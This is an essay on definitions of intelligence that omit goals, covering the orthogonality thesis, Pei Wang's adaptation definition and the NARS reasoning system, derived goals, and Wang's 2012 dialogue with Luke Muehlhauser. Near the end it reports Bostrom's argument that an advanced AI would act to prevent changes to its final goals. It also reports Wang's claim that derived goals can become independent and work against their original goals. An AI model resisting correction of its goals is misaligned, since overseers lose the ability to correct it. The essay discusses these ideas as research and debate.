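# Definitions of intelligence that leave goals out: adaptation, prediction, compression and skill acquisition

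## Final goals, orthogonality and what a goal-free definition leaves out

Psychologists, philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers have proposed many definitions of intelligence but have not agreed on one. Many of the definitions describe it as the ability to achieve one's goals. A smaller group describes it as adaptation, prediction, data compression or the efficient learning of new skills, without mentioning what the system is trying to achieve, or whether it is trying to achieve anything. This difference bears on a dispute over whether a very intelligent machine would, because of its intelligence, also have sensible or benevolent goals.

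### Final goals and the orthogonality thesis

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the example of filing a tax return. Most people in contemporary societies aim to file one because doing so averts trouble that would interfere with things they care about. If the tax were abolished, they would no longer have that goal, but they would still want to live comfortably or look after their children.

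Bostrom's paper also contains the orthogonality thesis. He imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". His examples are deliberately odd, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating decimals of pi for ever. The claim is about which agents are possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal would be easy in practice. He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated motivations, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

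The orthogonality thesis draws on an old philosophical question, whether understanding something can by itself move anyone to act. David Hume thought it could not, because beliefs motivate action only when combined with a desire. On his view, a machine could learn every fact, including moral facts, and still care only about pi. Bostrom takes support from Hume but doesn't rely on him, because he uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit held that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, since he needs only the weaker claim that the man may be perfectly intelligent and may plan flawlessly for his strange preferences.

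Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defends a narrower version of the thesis. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the intelligence of the agent that has them. An agent whose goal is to be much less efficient would be unlikely to have become intelligent. Other goals are too unwieldy. An agent cannot function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. Armstrong's restricted thesis is that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided that the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence. He supports it partly with AIXI, an uncomputable model of an agent that pursues whatever reward it is given. He makes a weaker claim about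 machines that people could build, which is that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on their final goals.

### Definitions with a goal in them

All of this depends on what intelligence means. Bostrom takes it to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", where means-ends reasoning is working out how to achieve a given end.

The other definition that dominates the literature on risks from AI comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they looked for common features in ten definitions by psychologists and others. Many of the ten refer to success, or to profiting from experience, and they reasoned that success implies some kind of objective. They concluded: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula for this adds up an agent's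 expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), a survey of work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, adopts the definition because it "measures what matters for control". If two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the one that is far better at achieving goals will typically get its way. Hutter is an author of both papers, so the endorsement is hardly independent, but the reason is a good one. The definition has also lasted, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes its emphasis on performance across many environments but objects to its preference for simple ones.

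Not everyone accepts that an intelligent system must be an agent with a goal. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) treats the Legg-Hutter definition as problematic from the start. Everitt and his co-authors also report Eric Drexler's argument that increasingly automated AI research could become superhumanly intelligent without any part of it planning to achieve a goal.

### Definitions without one

Four definitions leave the system's goals out of their wording. Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Jeff Hawkins identifies it with the constant predictions that the neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain, makes about upcoming sensory input. Marcus Hutter founded the Hutter Prize for programs that losslessly compress a large extract from Wikipedia, on the view that compressing text well takes intelligence.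 François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) equates intelligence with how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its amount of practice and how much the new tasks differ from the old.

The idea has precedents in psychology. Legg and Hutter reviewed definitions that include Alfred Binet's "faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances" and Herbert Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity". Their companion list, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), lists Wang's definition among others about achieving goals. Legg and Hutter see little conflict between definitions with and without goals. They argue that a definition in terms of goals already covers reasoning, planning and learning, because these abilities help people to achieve goals.

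A defender of the goal-free definitions can reply that the abilities come first and that goals are one use for them. Legg and Hutter come close to granting this when they allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense". They then drop the possibility, arguing that such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That argument is fair for an agent that never acts, but it is less convincing for a compressor, whose output length anyone can measure, or for a predictor, whose forecasts anyone can check against what happened.

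Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with intricate structure in which the reward is always at its maximum, whatever the agent does. An agent that sits still there achieves its goal as fully as one that has worked out every regularity. A test of prediction would distinguish the two agents, but a test of goal achievement in that environment would not.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions and finds that predictive ability explains a great deal and is well suited to testing, but doesn't adequately explain how predictions lead to behaviour or benefit. Chen therefore adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions. But benefit depends on some measure of what is worth having, so the revised definition needs a goal, which the original left out.

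### Why the wording matters for the thesis

If intelligence means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are, its separation from the content of those goals looks built into the definition. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) argues that if intelligence is sophisticated means-end reasoning, almost any degree of it is compatible with almost any set of goals. Armstrong calls the orthogonality thesis "trivially true" for programs that plan by maximizing an explicit utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, because one can replace that function with another. For example, reversing the sign of a conventional chess program's position ratings makes the same search, with the same depth and speed, look for the quickest way to lose.

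Even here, the definition settles only what would count as a highly intelligent calculator of pi, not whether one can exist. Neural networks, evolved programs and human beings have no separate utility function to swap, so Armstrong treats them as harder cases and argues for them one by one. He points out, for instance, that a person with a gun to the head will put great effort into whatever the gunman wants, and that the gun has not changed the person's intelligence. This is an observation about people that does not follow from any definition of intelligence.

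Legg and Hutter's measure is also less neutral about goals than their definition suggests. They considered building a goal into each agent but decided against it because that would limit each agent to a single goal. Instead, the environment sends a reward signal, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible. A machine that ignored the signal and calculated pi would score badly, however well it calculated. So in a narrow sense, all high-scoring agents have the same goal, though what earns the reward varies between environments.

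Under a goal-free definition of intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes a different claim that needs an argument. If intelligence is adaptation, the claim is that more or less any capacity for adaptation can go with more or less any final goal. The meaning of "adaptation" does not guarantee this. Someone might hold that a system that adapts well enough will also revise what it pursues, perhaps in a predictable direction, and the definition neither supports nor refutes that view. If intelligence is prediction or compression, a system might also have no final goal at all, so it would have no goal for the thesis to pair with its intelligence.

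Wang and Chen both take their criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a scientific replacement for an everyday concept can be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. It should be close to ordinary use, exact, fruitful for research and simple. On this view, there is no true definition of intelligence that could settle whether the orthogonality thesis holds. Changing the definition changes what the thesis claims without changing the machines it describes.

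The choice of definition still affects whether it makes sense to ask about "superintelligence". Wang observes that if intelligence depends on how many problems a system can solve, machines can become more intelligent than people and probably will. If it is a set of principles, as he prefers, a machine that follows those principles may beat people at particular problems, but there is no higher level of intelligence for it to reach.

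### Three places where a goal can appear

A definition may leave out the system's goals and still depend on a goal somewhere else. That goal may be the evaluator's standard, by which an outside judge counts a result as good, or the training objective, the quantity that a learning procedure adjusts the system to improve. Both are distinct from the system's own final goal.

A thermostat shows that the standard people judge a system by, its training objective and its own goal need not go together. The householder judges the thermostat by whether the rooms are comfortable, and perhaps by the heating bill. An ordinary thermostat has no training objective, because no learning procedure adjusted it. Whether it has a goal of its own depends on the test. Armstrong, who calls the question "very tricky", uses an informal test under which an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very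 different starting positions. A thermostat that brings both a freezing room and a cool one to 20 degrees passes, which suggests that the test is easy to pass. Even by this test, the thermostat's goal is not the householder's, because a hot lamp beside the sensor will keep the heating off while the bedrooms go cold.

Legg and Hutter make a similar distinction for animals. A dog that learns a trick for treats has, in the narrow sense, the goal of getting treats, while the trick is what the trainer wants.

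Suppose a programmer trains a neural network on records of amateur chess games, with the sole objective of predicting the next move. To keep its error low, the network has to predict blunders where amateurs tend to make them. If the network then plays by choosing whichever move it rates most likely, a tournament director will score it by games won, which played no part in its training. A psychologist who wants a model of human error may rate the same network highly for the moves that lost. Neither score shows that the network pursues a goal, and "it is trying to win" would be a poor description of a player that reproduces blunders. If the programmer adds a search procedure that looks ahead for winning positions, the combined program does steer towards winning, and it is much more reasonable to say that it has a goal, although the predictor inside it has not changed.

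The same question applies to adaptation, prediction, compression and skill. Someone has to decide what counts as being well adapted, which text the program should compress, or which tasks are worth learning. If the goal is only an evaluator's standard, the definition can still count as goal-free, because the evaluator's purposes are not the system's. A training objective is a more doubtful case, since a system may or may not come to pursue the quantity it was trained to optimize. A definition fails to leave goals out only if it cannot apply to a system without a final goal of its own.

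## Wang's definition: adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge ...". The definition doesn't mention goals. Wang has used it since at least 1995 and has built a reasoning program around it.

The definition grew out of a comparison between ordinary programs, which do something in one predetermined, correct way, and minds, which do their best in all sorts of situations with whatever they have. In the textbook sense that Wang uses, solving a problem by computation means defining it as a function from inputs to outputs, finding an algorithm for that function and implementing the algorithm on a machine. People often can't complete one of these steps. Nobody can write down the function for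 choosing a good career. A child who has never learned long division faces a well-defined problem but doesn't know an algorithm for it. A chess player knows that an exhaustive search would find the best move but has no time to carry it out. People still get by in such cases, and Wang thinks the word "intelligence" refers to this ability.

### Finite, real-time and open

Wang calls these working conditions the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources, or AIKR. A system has sufficient knowledge for a given problem if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has enough time to run that procedure.

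AIKR requires a system to be finite, to work in real time and to be open. Every physical machine has limited speed and memory, but Wang also requires the system to manage them. Working in real time means that a new task can arrive at any moment, even when the system is busy, and that every task has some time pressure, so a correct answer may be useless if it comes late. An open system accepts tasks with any content, provided they arrive in a form it can read. It has to cope reasonably with information that contradicts its beliefs and with tasks beyond its present skills.

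A doctor alone on the night shift in a small hospital works under these conditions. Patients come in at any hour, with any complaint, and the doctor cannot see them all at once. The doctor has a good procedure for a sprained ankle, but AIKR describes the job as a whole, not each task. Wang holds that a system can solve a problem even though its knowledge was insufficient, because the insufficiency exists when the system starts on the task. For example, the doctor may start examining a patient at eleven without a diagnosis and reach one at midnight.

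"Insufficient" is also stricter than "limited". Wang acknowledges the influence of Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality, which holds that people make decisions without considering every possibility. But a system with limited means can do very well by accepting only the tasks it can handle, as a chess program does by playing only chess. An open system cannot restrict its tasks in this way.

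### Adaptation as an attempt

Under AIKR, no answer is guaranteed, because the future may not resemble the past and the system always has to ignore some possibilities it knows to be relevant. Some strategies are still better than others, and Wang explains why in terms of adaptation, by which he means using past experience to predict future situations and bounded resources to meet unbounded demands.

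Wang's definition excludes evolution, because adaptation in his sense happens within a single system's lifetime and depends on its experience. In evolution, changes arise regardless of experience and the environment then selects among them. Wang also says that adaptation "refers to the attempt, not the consequence". A system that adjusts its behaviour based on its past will do better only if the future is similar in the ways that matter. If the future is very different, the adjustment may make things worse, but Wang still counts it as adaptive.

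Suppose a farmer has learned over twenty years to sow in the second week of April, then loses the crop to a freak frost in May. A neighbour who sowed late out of laziness has a good harvest. By Wang's standard the farmer behaved more intelligently, because the farmer's choice fitted the experience available at the time. It seems right not to count luck as intelligence. Wang calls this standard relative rationality, which means getting the best result that the available knowledge and resources allow.

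Wang treats "having a constant and invariant ability" as the opposite of intelligence. People call this instinct in animals and computation in computers. A system with a fixed ability can outperform an intelligent one. Instinct is simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, and neither instinct nor intelligence helps in a completely unpredictable one. Intelligence has the advantage when the environment changes, but not too fast or too radically.

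Wang contrasts intelligence with computation, but he accepts that an intelligent machine would ultimately follow algorithms. He places the difference in how a system handles individual tasks. A sorting program gives the same output for the same list every time, while a system that has learned something between two identical requests may handle the second one differently. A critic could reply that everything the machine does, from its initial state through all the input it ever receives, is still one long computation. Wang would not deny that someone could record the process afterwards and call the record an algorithm, but he argues that the process may never happen again, so the record would be of no use to the system or its designers. The contrast is therefore about which description of the machine is useful, since the hardware does the same sort of thing in both cases.

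### How NARS handles evidence

Wang offers his program, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), as one way to implement his definition. It starts with very few skills. Its designers fix its grammar, inference rules and control routines, but it keeps its beliefs, goals and skills in a memory that it builds up from experience and can always revise.

The rules of inference apply to any subject. For each task, NARS combines them step by step, using the beliefs it selects at that moment. It divides its time among many tasks according to priorities based on experience, and it cannot process any of them exhaustively. The same question may therefore get different answers at different times. Wang argues that attention, forgetting and the association of ideas all result from this allocation of resources and need no separate programming.

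A conventional reasoning system starts from axioms that it treats as true and derives further truths from them. A system under AIKR has no such starting points. In NARS the "truth-value" of a statement records how far past evidence supports it, and it consists of two numbers:

frequency = positive evidence / all evidence

confidence = all evidence / (all evidence + k)

Here k is a positive constant, set to 1 in this example. Suppose NARS is assessing the statement that the morning bus arrives on time, and the bus has been on time on 8 of 10 mornings. The frequency is 8/10, or 0.8, and the confidence is 10/11, or about 0.91. Over the next 20 mornings, the bus is on time only 4 times. The combined record is 12 of 30 mornings, so the frequency falls to 0.4, while the confidence rises to 30/31, or about 0.97.

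Confidence goes up here even though the statement does worse, because confidence measures how little the next piece of evidence could change the frequency, not how likely the statement is to be true. After 10 mornings, one more would move the frequency to either 8/11 (0.73) or 9/11 (0.82). After 30 mornings, one more would move it to either 12/31 (0.39) or 13/31 (0.42). The gap between the two possible results shrinks from 1/11 to 1/31, and in each case it equals 1 minus the confidence. Since k is greater than zero, no finite amount of evidence can raise the confidence to 1, so every belief remains open to revision.

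A single probability of 0.8 would not distinguish 8 punctual mornings out of 10 from 800 out of 1,000. This alone is a weak argument against probability theory, because a statistician can record the difference with a probability distribution over the possible frequencies. Wang also argues that a system under AIKR cannot guarantee that its beliefs are consistent. NARS tries to reduce inconsistencies as it finds them, but it does not assume that its beliefs are consistent.

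The example also shows why adaptation can fail. If the bus company introduced a new timetable on the eleventh morning, the rate since then (4 in 20, or 0.2) is a better forecast than the pooled rate of 0.4. Pooling is reasonable only when the system has no sign of a change.

Neither number measures whether a late bus is good or bad. The truth-value would be equally useful to a commuter who wants to catch the bus and a schoolboy who hopes to miss it, so this part of NARS, at least, is neutral between goals.

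### AIXI and superintelligence

Wang compares NARS with AIXI, which weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. He objects mainly that AIXI needs infinite computing resources. He quotes Legg and Hutter, who considered adding resource limits to their definition of intelligence but rejected this as "either superfluous, or wrong", because people do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. Wang replies that every test of intelligence he knows has a stated or unstated time limit. He adds that AIXI basically evaluates every possibility and picks the best, which people do not usually regard as an intelligent way to solve a problem.

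He also objects that AIXI treats its environment as a fixed, computable probability distribution. On his reading, the agent's actions can change the rewards it receives but cannot change the environment. This is too strong, because in Legg and Hutter's framework the environment's next response can depend on everything the agent has done so far, and only the underlying rule stays fixed.

AIXI learns from experience, but it fails Wang's definition because it has unlimited resources. Wang says that Legg and Hutter's definition addresses a fundamentally different problem from his, not that it is wrong. The difference matters for the orthogonality thesis because Armstrong's defence of it relies partly on AIXI. Someone who accepts Wang's definition would not regard AIXI as an example of high intelligence, and would want to know whether a finite system can also be given any goal.

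Wang's doubts about superintelligence follow from his view of intelligence as a set of principles. He argues that people who build an intelligent machine have already understood those principles, and that the machine will remain comprehensible because it always follows them. He thinks "artificial god" would better describe a being that worked on principles beyond human comprehension, and he sees no use in discussing something incomprehensible by definition. He also thinks there is nothing definite to discuss about machines that improve their own intelligence until someone explains what "improving intelligence" means.

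Wang expressed this with graphs in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). S(t) is a score for how well a system solves problems at time t, and S′(t) is the score's rate of change.

| Type of system | Problem-solving score, S(t) | Rate of change, S′(t) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | Constant | Zero |
| Machine learning as usually practised | Rises, then levels off | Positive at first, then falls towards zero |
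| Adaptation, as in NARS | Need not level off | Roughly constant |
| Superintelligence | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |

Wang calls the score "skill" or "expertise" and thinks that its rate of change is closer to what people mean by intelligence. He points out that the original intelligence quotient divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age, so it measured how fast the child had developed. Human beings start with fairly similar abilities, so the better problem-solver is usually also the better learner. This does not hold for computers, because someone can program a machine to do well on an IQ test even if it can do and learn nothing else. A superintelligence would need a rate of change that itself kept increasing, which Wang treats as only a theoretical possibility.

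This argument rules out less than it appears to. A constant rate can still be very high. A machine that learned ten times as fast as any person would follow the same comprehensible principles, and its score would eventually pass any fixed human level. Wang's online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, implies that such a machine would be more intelligent than people, because it ranks one system above another if, other things being equal, it adapts faster, accepts more forms of input or uses its resources more efficiently. The worry about superintelligence requires only such a machine. Understanding the machine's principles would not be enough to predict its behavior, either. Someone who knew every rule in NARS could not say what it would conclude after years of experience that nobody else had seen.

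### Adapting without a goal

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* devoted an issue to Wang's paper, *Special Issue “On Defining Artificial Intelligence”* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020), with about a hundred pages of commentaries and a response from Wang. The commentators included Legg and Chollet, who have proposed competing definitions. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objected that Wang had defined intelligence in general rather than artificial intelligence.

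Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, pointed out that the phrase "adapt to its environment" does not alone require a system to have any beliefs, actions, tasks or problems, and that readers need the two and a half pages of explanation that follow to understand it. His complaint was that the phrase is inexact, but it also leaves open what a system would be adapting for.

Many things change in response to their surroundings without being intelligent. A footpath across a field gets deeper where more people walk, so its shape depends on its history and suits the people who use it. Wang's definition excludes the path because it processes no information, predicts nothing and has no demands to meet. But a demand is a task, which a system can do well or badly. If there is nothing to do better or worse at, it is hard to see how adaptation would differ from mere change.

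The online book explicitly includes goals in its definition of intelligence, which it describes as an experience-driven form of adaptation, the ability of a system "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources". The book treats each concrete goal as a problem and the related actions as its solution. Its distinction between instinct and intelligence therefore also depends on goals. An instinctive system always gives the same solution to the same problem, while an intelligent one changes its solutions as it learns. A system without goals would have no problems in this sense, so it would be neither instinctive nor intelligent.

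If both texts express the same idea, the 2019 wording still implies a goal without mentioning it. The goal can be modest, and the system can acquire it while running, as when a user types in a question. This is a much weaker requirement than a single final goal that governs everything the system does.

Bowen Xu, also at Temple, explains "adapt" using both an evaluator's standard and the system's own goals. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, says that a system adapts if its performance, "evaluated by certain metrics", tends to improve when the environment is relatively stable, and if its internal state changes in certain directions. He adds that these changes are not arbitrary because the system has goals. His definition of intelligence also differs from Wang's in requiring limited rather than insufficient resources. Under Xu's definition, a neural network can count as intelligent during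 training but not afterwards, and exhaustive search does not count, however hard the problems it can solve. For general intelligence, Xu adds an open environment, in which limited resources become insufficient, and he considers the result almost equivalent to Wang's definition.

The same thing happens when other researchers try to make adaptation precise. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a survey that favors defining intelligence as adaptability, cites a formal version that measures the ability to complete a wide range of tasks. Wang's S′(t) is the rate of change of a problem-solving score, so it also depends on someone choosing the problems. Nor does it fit easily with his claim that adaptation is the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. The farmer's decision to sow in April was adaptive by the 2019 account, but a score based on that year's harvest would have gone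 down.

Wang's account of adaptation includes predicting the future, and a system can predict well or badly without wanting anything. A defender of the goal-free reading could therefore say that prediction is the only standard needed. But a finite system cannot predict everything. It has to divide its time between, say, forecasting the bus and forecasting the weather, and accuracy alone does not determine which forecast is more worth having. A designer could tell the system to work on whatever would reduce its total error most, but adding up errors about buses and rain requires deciding how much each kind counts. A predictor with unlimited resources would avoid most of this problem because it could make every forecast. AIKR, the most distinctive part of Wang's definition, therefore makes some ranking of tasks unavoidable, though the ranking may come from the user instead of the system.

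### How much should success count?

Some of Wang's commentators wanted more emphasis on success. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agreed that coping with scarce knowledge and resources is a key sign of intelligence, and that an organism such as a nematode worm can thrive without it because its needs are simple. But they thought the definition left out two kinds of intelligent system.

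They called one kind the Resilient Expert, which has so much knowledge and so many backup mechanisms that it rarely runs short of anything. Bees, for instance, navigate by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarization of light and a record of their own movements, so they can still find their way on a cloudy day. The other kind, the Fragile Genius, does something impressive but copes badly with uncertainty. Their example is a composer of brilliant symphonies who cannot reliably get fed or dressed. They suggested giving task difficulty and success a somewhat larger role in the definition.

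The composer is a weak counterexample. Nobody has an algorithm for writing a great symphony, so the composer works with insufficient knowledge in music, and learned to do so within one lifetime. Such a person adapts very well in one area and badly in others. The bee is a harder case for Wang. To the extent that its abilities evolved, he would call them instinct, which means denying intelligence to an animal whose behaviour many people find intelligent.

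In his 2022 paper, Wang holds that problem-solving ability and the ability to learn need separate measurements, which suggests how he would deal with both cases. Crosby and Shevlin's examples would show great skill, and whether they also showed great intelligence would depend on how the skill came about. This is consistent, but it moves the definition further from ordinary speech, in which people readily call a brilliant composer intelligent without asking how fast the composer learned. Crosby and Shevlin's amendment would bring in an evaluator's standard, because someone has to judge which tasks are difficult or impressive, but it would not require the system to have any particular goal.

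Xu and Ren (2022), in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, proposed testing adaptation in artificial worlds whose causal rules change over time, so that programmers cannot solve the problems in advance. Each problem consists of a current state and a target state, and the agent scores more for reaching the target with fewer observations and in less time. Xu and Ren call the result only a lower bound on intelligence, because an agent "may choose to do nothing at all", and they would let developers adjust the agent's parameters to make it more willing to solve the problems. The test therefore depends on the agent pursuing the targets, although their idea of intelligence allows for an agent that could reach them but doesn't try.

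In his response to Melanie Mitchell's “Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence” (2024), Xu also criticized defining intelligence as reward maximization, arguing that it misleads people into imagining a machine with a single goal. NARS has many goals and must divide its limited time among them. It stores its goals and beliefs in memory, which changes with experience, while the rules that Wang identifies with intelligence stay fixed. This is close to the separation between intelligence and goals that the orthogonality thesis describes, except that such a system may not keep the goals it started with.

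## How goals are derived and change in Wang's adaptive systems

*The self-organization of goals*, a section of Wang's online book, describes how a system loses some goals and gains others. NARS does this with calculations simple enough to do by hand.

### From an original goal to a derived one

An original goal comes from outside the system. In NARS, it is any task that a user or another machine enters, and a new copy of NARS has no goals until it receives one. In people and animals, Wang counts innate biological drives as original goals.

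A system derives a new goal from an existing goal and a belief. If it wants one event to happen and believes that a second event would bring about the first, it can adopt the second event as a goal. Wang thinks nearly every original goal requires derived goals, because surviving, reproducing or serving people can't be done in a single step.

NARS does not act on a derived goal immediately, because the action might ruin something more important. It first uses the goal to adjust the event's desire-value, which records how desirable the event is according to all the goals the system has considered so far. The desire-value is defined as the truth-value of the statement that the event leads to the system's desired state, so it has a frequency and a confidence, like any belief. The "desired state" is the designers' term for all the system's current goals together and is not stored in its memory.

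NARS pursues an event only if its desirability exceeds a threshold, which designers can raise to make the system more cautious. If the event is an action NARS can perform, it performs it. Otherwise, it looks for relevant beliefs and derives further goals.

From then on, NARS processes the derived goal independently of its parent, whereas a subroutine in a conventional program runs only as part of the routine that called it. Hahm, Xu and Wang write in *Goal Generation and Management in NARS* (2021) that derived goals serve their parent goals but also "represent independent motivation". Wang chose this design because remembering where every goal came from, and checking whether the reason still holds, would take time and memory that a system under AIKR does not have. It may also be useful to keep a goal after its parent has gone, because the parent may return or another goal may need the same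 thing. Wang takes the idea of independent derived goals from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1937 described the "functional autonomy" of human motives. NARS does keep a limited record of where a derived goal came from.

### A worked example

Suppose a gardener gives a greenhouse run by NARS the goal of ripe tomatoes, with a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9. The system believes that a warm greenhouse leads to ripe tomatoes, and this belief has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9. Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, gives a rule for passing desire back from a result to its means:

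frequency = f₁ × f₂

confidence = f₁ × f₂ × c₁ × c₂

Here f₁ and c₁ belong to the belief, and f₂ and c₂ belong to the goal. Warmth therefore gets a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.729. To compare this with the threshold, NARS turns the two numbers into one, the expectation, which Hammer and Lofthouse, in *‘OpenNARS for Applications’*, define as follows:

expectation = confidence × (frequency − 0.5) + 0.5

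An event the system knows nothing about has an expectation of 0.5. Warmth has an expectation of 0.79, so if the threshold is 0.8, the heating stays off.

The gardener then adds a second goal, that the seedlings should sprout. The system believes equally strongly, on separate evidence, that warmth makes seedlings sprout, so this goal also gives warmth a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.729. Because the two results rest on separate evidence, NARS can add that evidence together. With the constant k set to 1, a confidence of 0.729 corresponds to 2.69 units of evidence. Doubling the evidence raises both the confidence and the expectation to 0.84, which is high enough for the system to turn on the heating.

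In autumn, after picking the tomatoes and planting out the seedlings, the gardener withdraws both goals. The evidence in favour of warmth remains, so the warmth goal still has an expectation of 0.84 and the system goes on heating an empty greenhouse. If nothing renews the warmth goal, its priority will fade and NARS may eventually drop it, though this would be because memory is limited, not because the original goals are gone.

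The result depends on the formula. Xu reports that earlier practice was sometimes to multiply only the two confidences. Warmth would then have had a confidence of 0.81 and an expectation of 0.82, and the tomatoes alone would have been enough to turn the heating on. Xu doubts that the desire-value functions in earlier versions of NARS were well justified. He proposes rewriting each goal as a statement that an event leads to the desired state, and then applying NARS's existing formula for reasoning with such statements. As of July 2026, researchers were still revising the rule that determines how easily a means becomes a goal.

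### Things to avoid

Xu's main subject is how a system should represent something it wants to avoid. NARS programmers have usually written "avoid being hurt" as the goal "not being hurt", and he shows that this can go wrong. Suppose a system has learned that pressing a button while a light is on leads to hurt 70 per cent of the time, and that pressing the button in general is followed by no hurt 90 per cent of the time. If "no hurt" is an ordinary goal, pressing the button looks like a good way to achieve it. The system will press when the light is off, which is pointless, and may press even when the light is on, because 0.9 is greater than 0.7.

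Xu's solution treats avoidance as a separate kind of motivation, which he calls an anti-goal. If hurt is an anti-goal, whatever leads to hurt also becomes one, and the fact that hurt rarely follows a press is no reason to press. Sometimes a system must act to avoid something, as when it turns on a fan to prevent overheating. For this, Xu requires evidence that overheating follows if the fan stays off and does not follow if the fan is on.

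Xu tested the rules on a small simulated system in four situations, each with a light, a button, and either food or hurt. The system pressed the button at random for 80 cycles, then acted on what it had inferred for another 80. In all four situations, it derived the expected decision about whether to press. The cases are deliberately minimal, so they show that the rules work as Xu intended but not how they would perform in a large system with thousands of conflicting goals.

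In the greenhouse, an anti-goal can undo what the derived goal has done. Suppose the gardener plants lettuces and tells the system to keep them from running to seed, an anti-goal with a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9. The system believes, with a frequency and confidence of 0.9, that warmth makes lettuces run to seed, so warmth becomes an anti-goal with a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.729. This is equivalent to a goal with a frequency of 0.1 and the same confidence. When NARS adds this to the earlier evidence, the frequency falls to 0.63 and the expectation to 0.62, and the heating goes off. Withdrawing the old instructions had no effect on the leftover goal, which only a new instruction and a new belief could correct.

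### Neutral at first, unpredictable later

Wang concludes from this process that intelligence is "morally neutral", because a system has no general way to restrict the content of the original goals it is given. He also concludes that goal alienation, in which a derived goal becomes an end in itself, is "an inevitable process in any truly intelligent system". Achieving the derived goal may then have little to do with its parent goal, or may even prevent the system from achieving the parent goal.

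The two claims are consistent, since one is about the goals a system can start with and the other is about what happens to those goals later. Together they imply that a designer who chooses a good original goal does not determine the system's later goals. Wang applies this to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. He argues that even if every other goal came from benign original goals, the consequences could still be evil.

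Wang considers preventing alienation, in which derived goals become independent of the original ones, by letting the system derive only goals that it can prove consistent with the originals. He objects that this would produce a conventional computer, which does only what users literally ask. He also thinks alienation is the source of much that people admire in one another. People now enjoy art, music and games for their own sake, whatever purposes these activities once served, and many high achievers take more pleasure in the work itself than in the money or fame it brings.

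### Wang's exchange with Muehlhauser

In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* of April 2012, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) argued for designing safe goals in advance. He was then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He asked Wang what he meant by AGI, and suggested that researchers should speed up work on safety and slow down work on capabilities.

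Wang wrote that if intelligence is adaptive, a friendly AI will be "mainly the result of proper education, not proper design". He thought AI designers were in the same position as parents, who cannot arrange in advance for their children never to become criminals.

Muehlhauser replied that the danger did not depend on his own definition. He said that a very broad range of agents about as adaptable as people, even under AIKR, would come to share certain instrumental goals, and he referred Wang to Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* for the argument. He also asked whether Wang thought more research always makes people safer, even research into making a bird flu virus deadlier.

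Wang could not obtain Bostrom's paper, but guessed that it made additional assumptions. He said an adaptive system's goals change with its experience, so nobody can restrict the goals without restricting the experience. He also doubted that humans could agree on which goals an AI should have. Even if they agreed and could enforce those goals, the system might still do harm out of ignorance in a new situation. He concluded that AI under AIKR could never be guaranteed safe, although people should do their best to make it safer.

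Muehlhauser replied that by intelligence he meant using resources efficiently to achieve goals, which covered systems like NARS and AIXI. Wang then repeated that designers can give a system any initial goals, but the same design with the same initial goals can end up with very different goals after different experiences. In his view, controlling an AI's morality therefore mainly means educating it well, especially in its early years, and researchers would learn how to do that by working with "baby AGIs".

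Muehlhauser raised the disagreement that matters most here only in his last message. He accepted that an AGI's instrumental goals would change with experience, but argued that an advanced one would have reasons to preserve its final goals. He quoted Bostrom's argument that an agent has a present reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in the future. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to play through *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes, he wrote, people could be fairly confident that it would do so. Wang ended the exchange the next day without answering Bostrom's argument, saying that both sides had made their beliefs clear.

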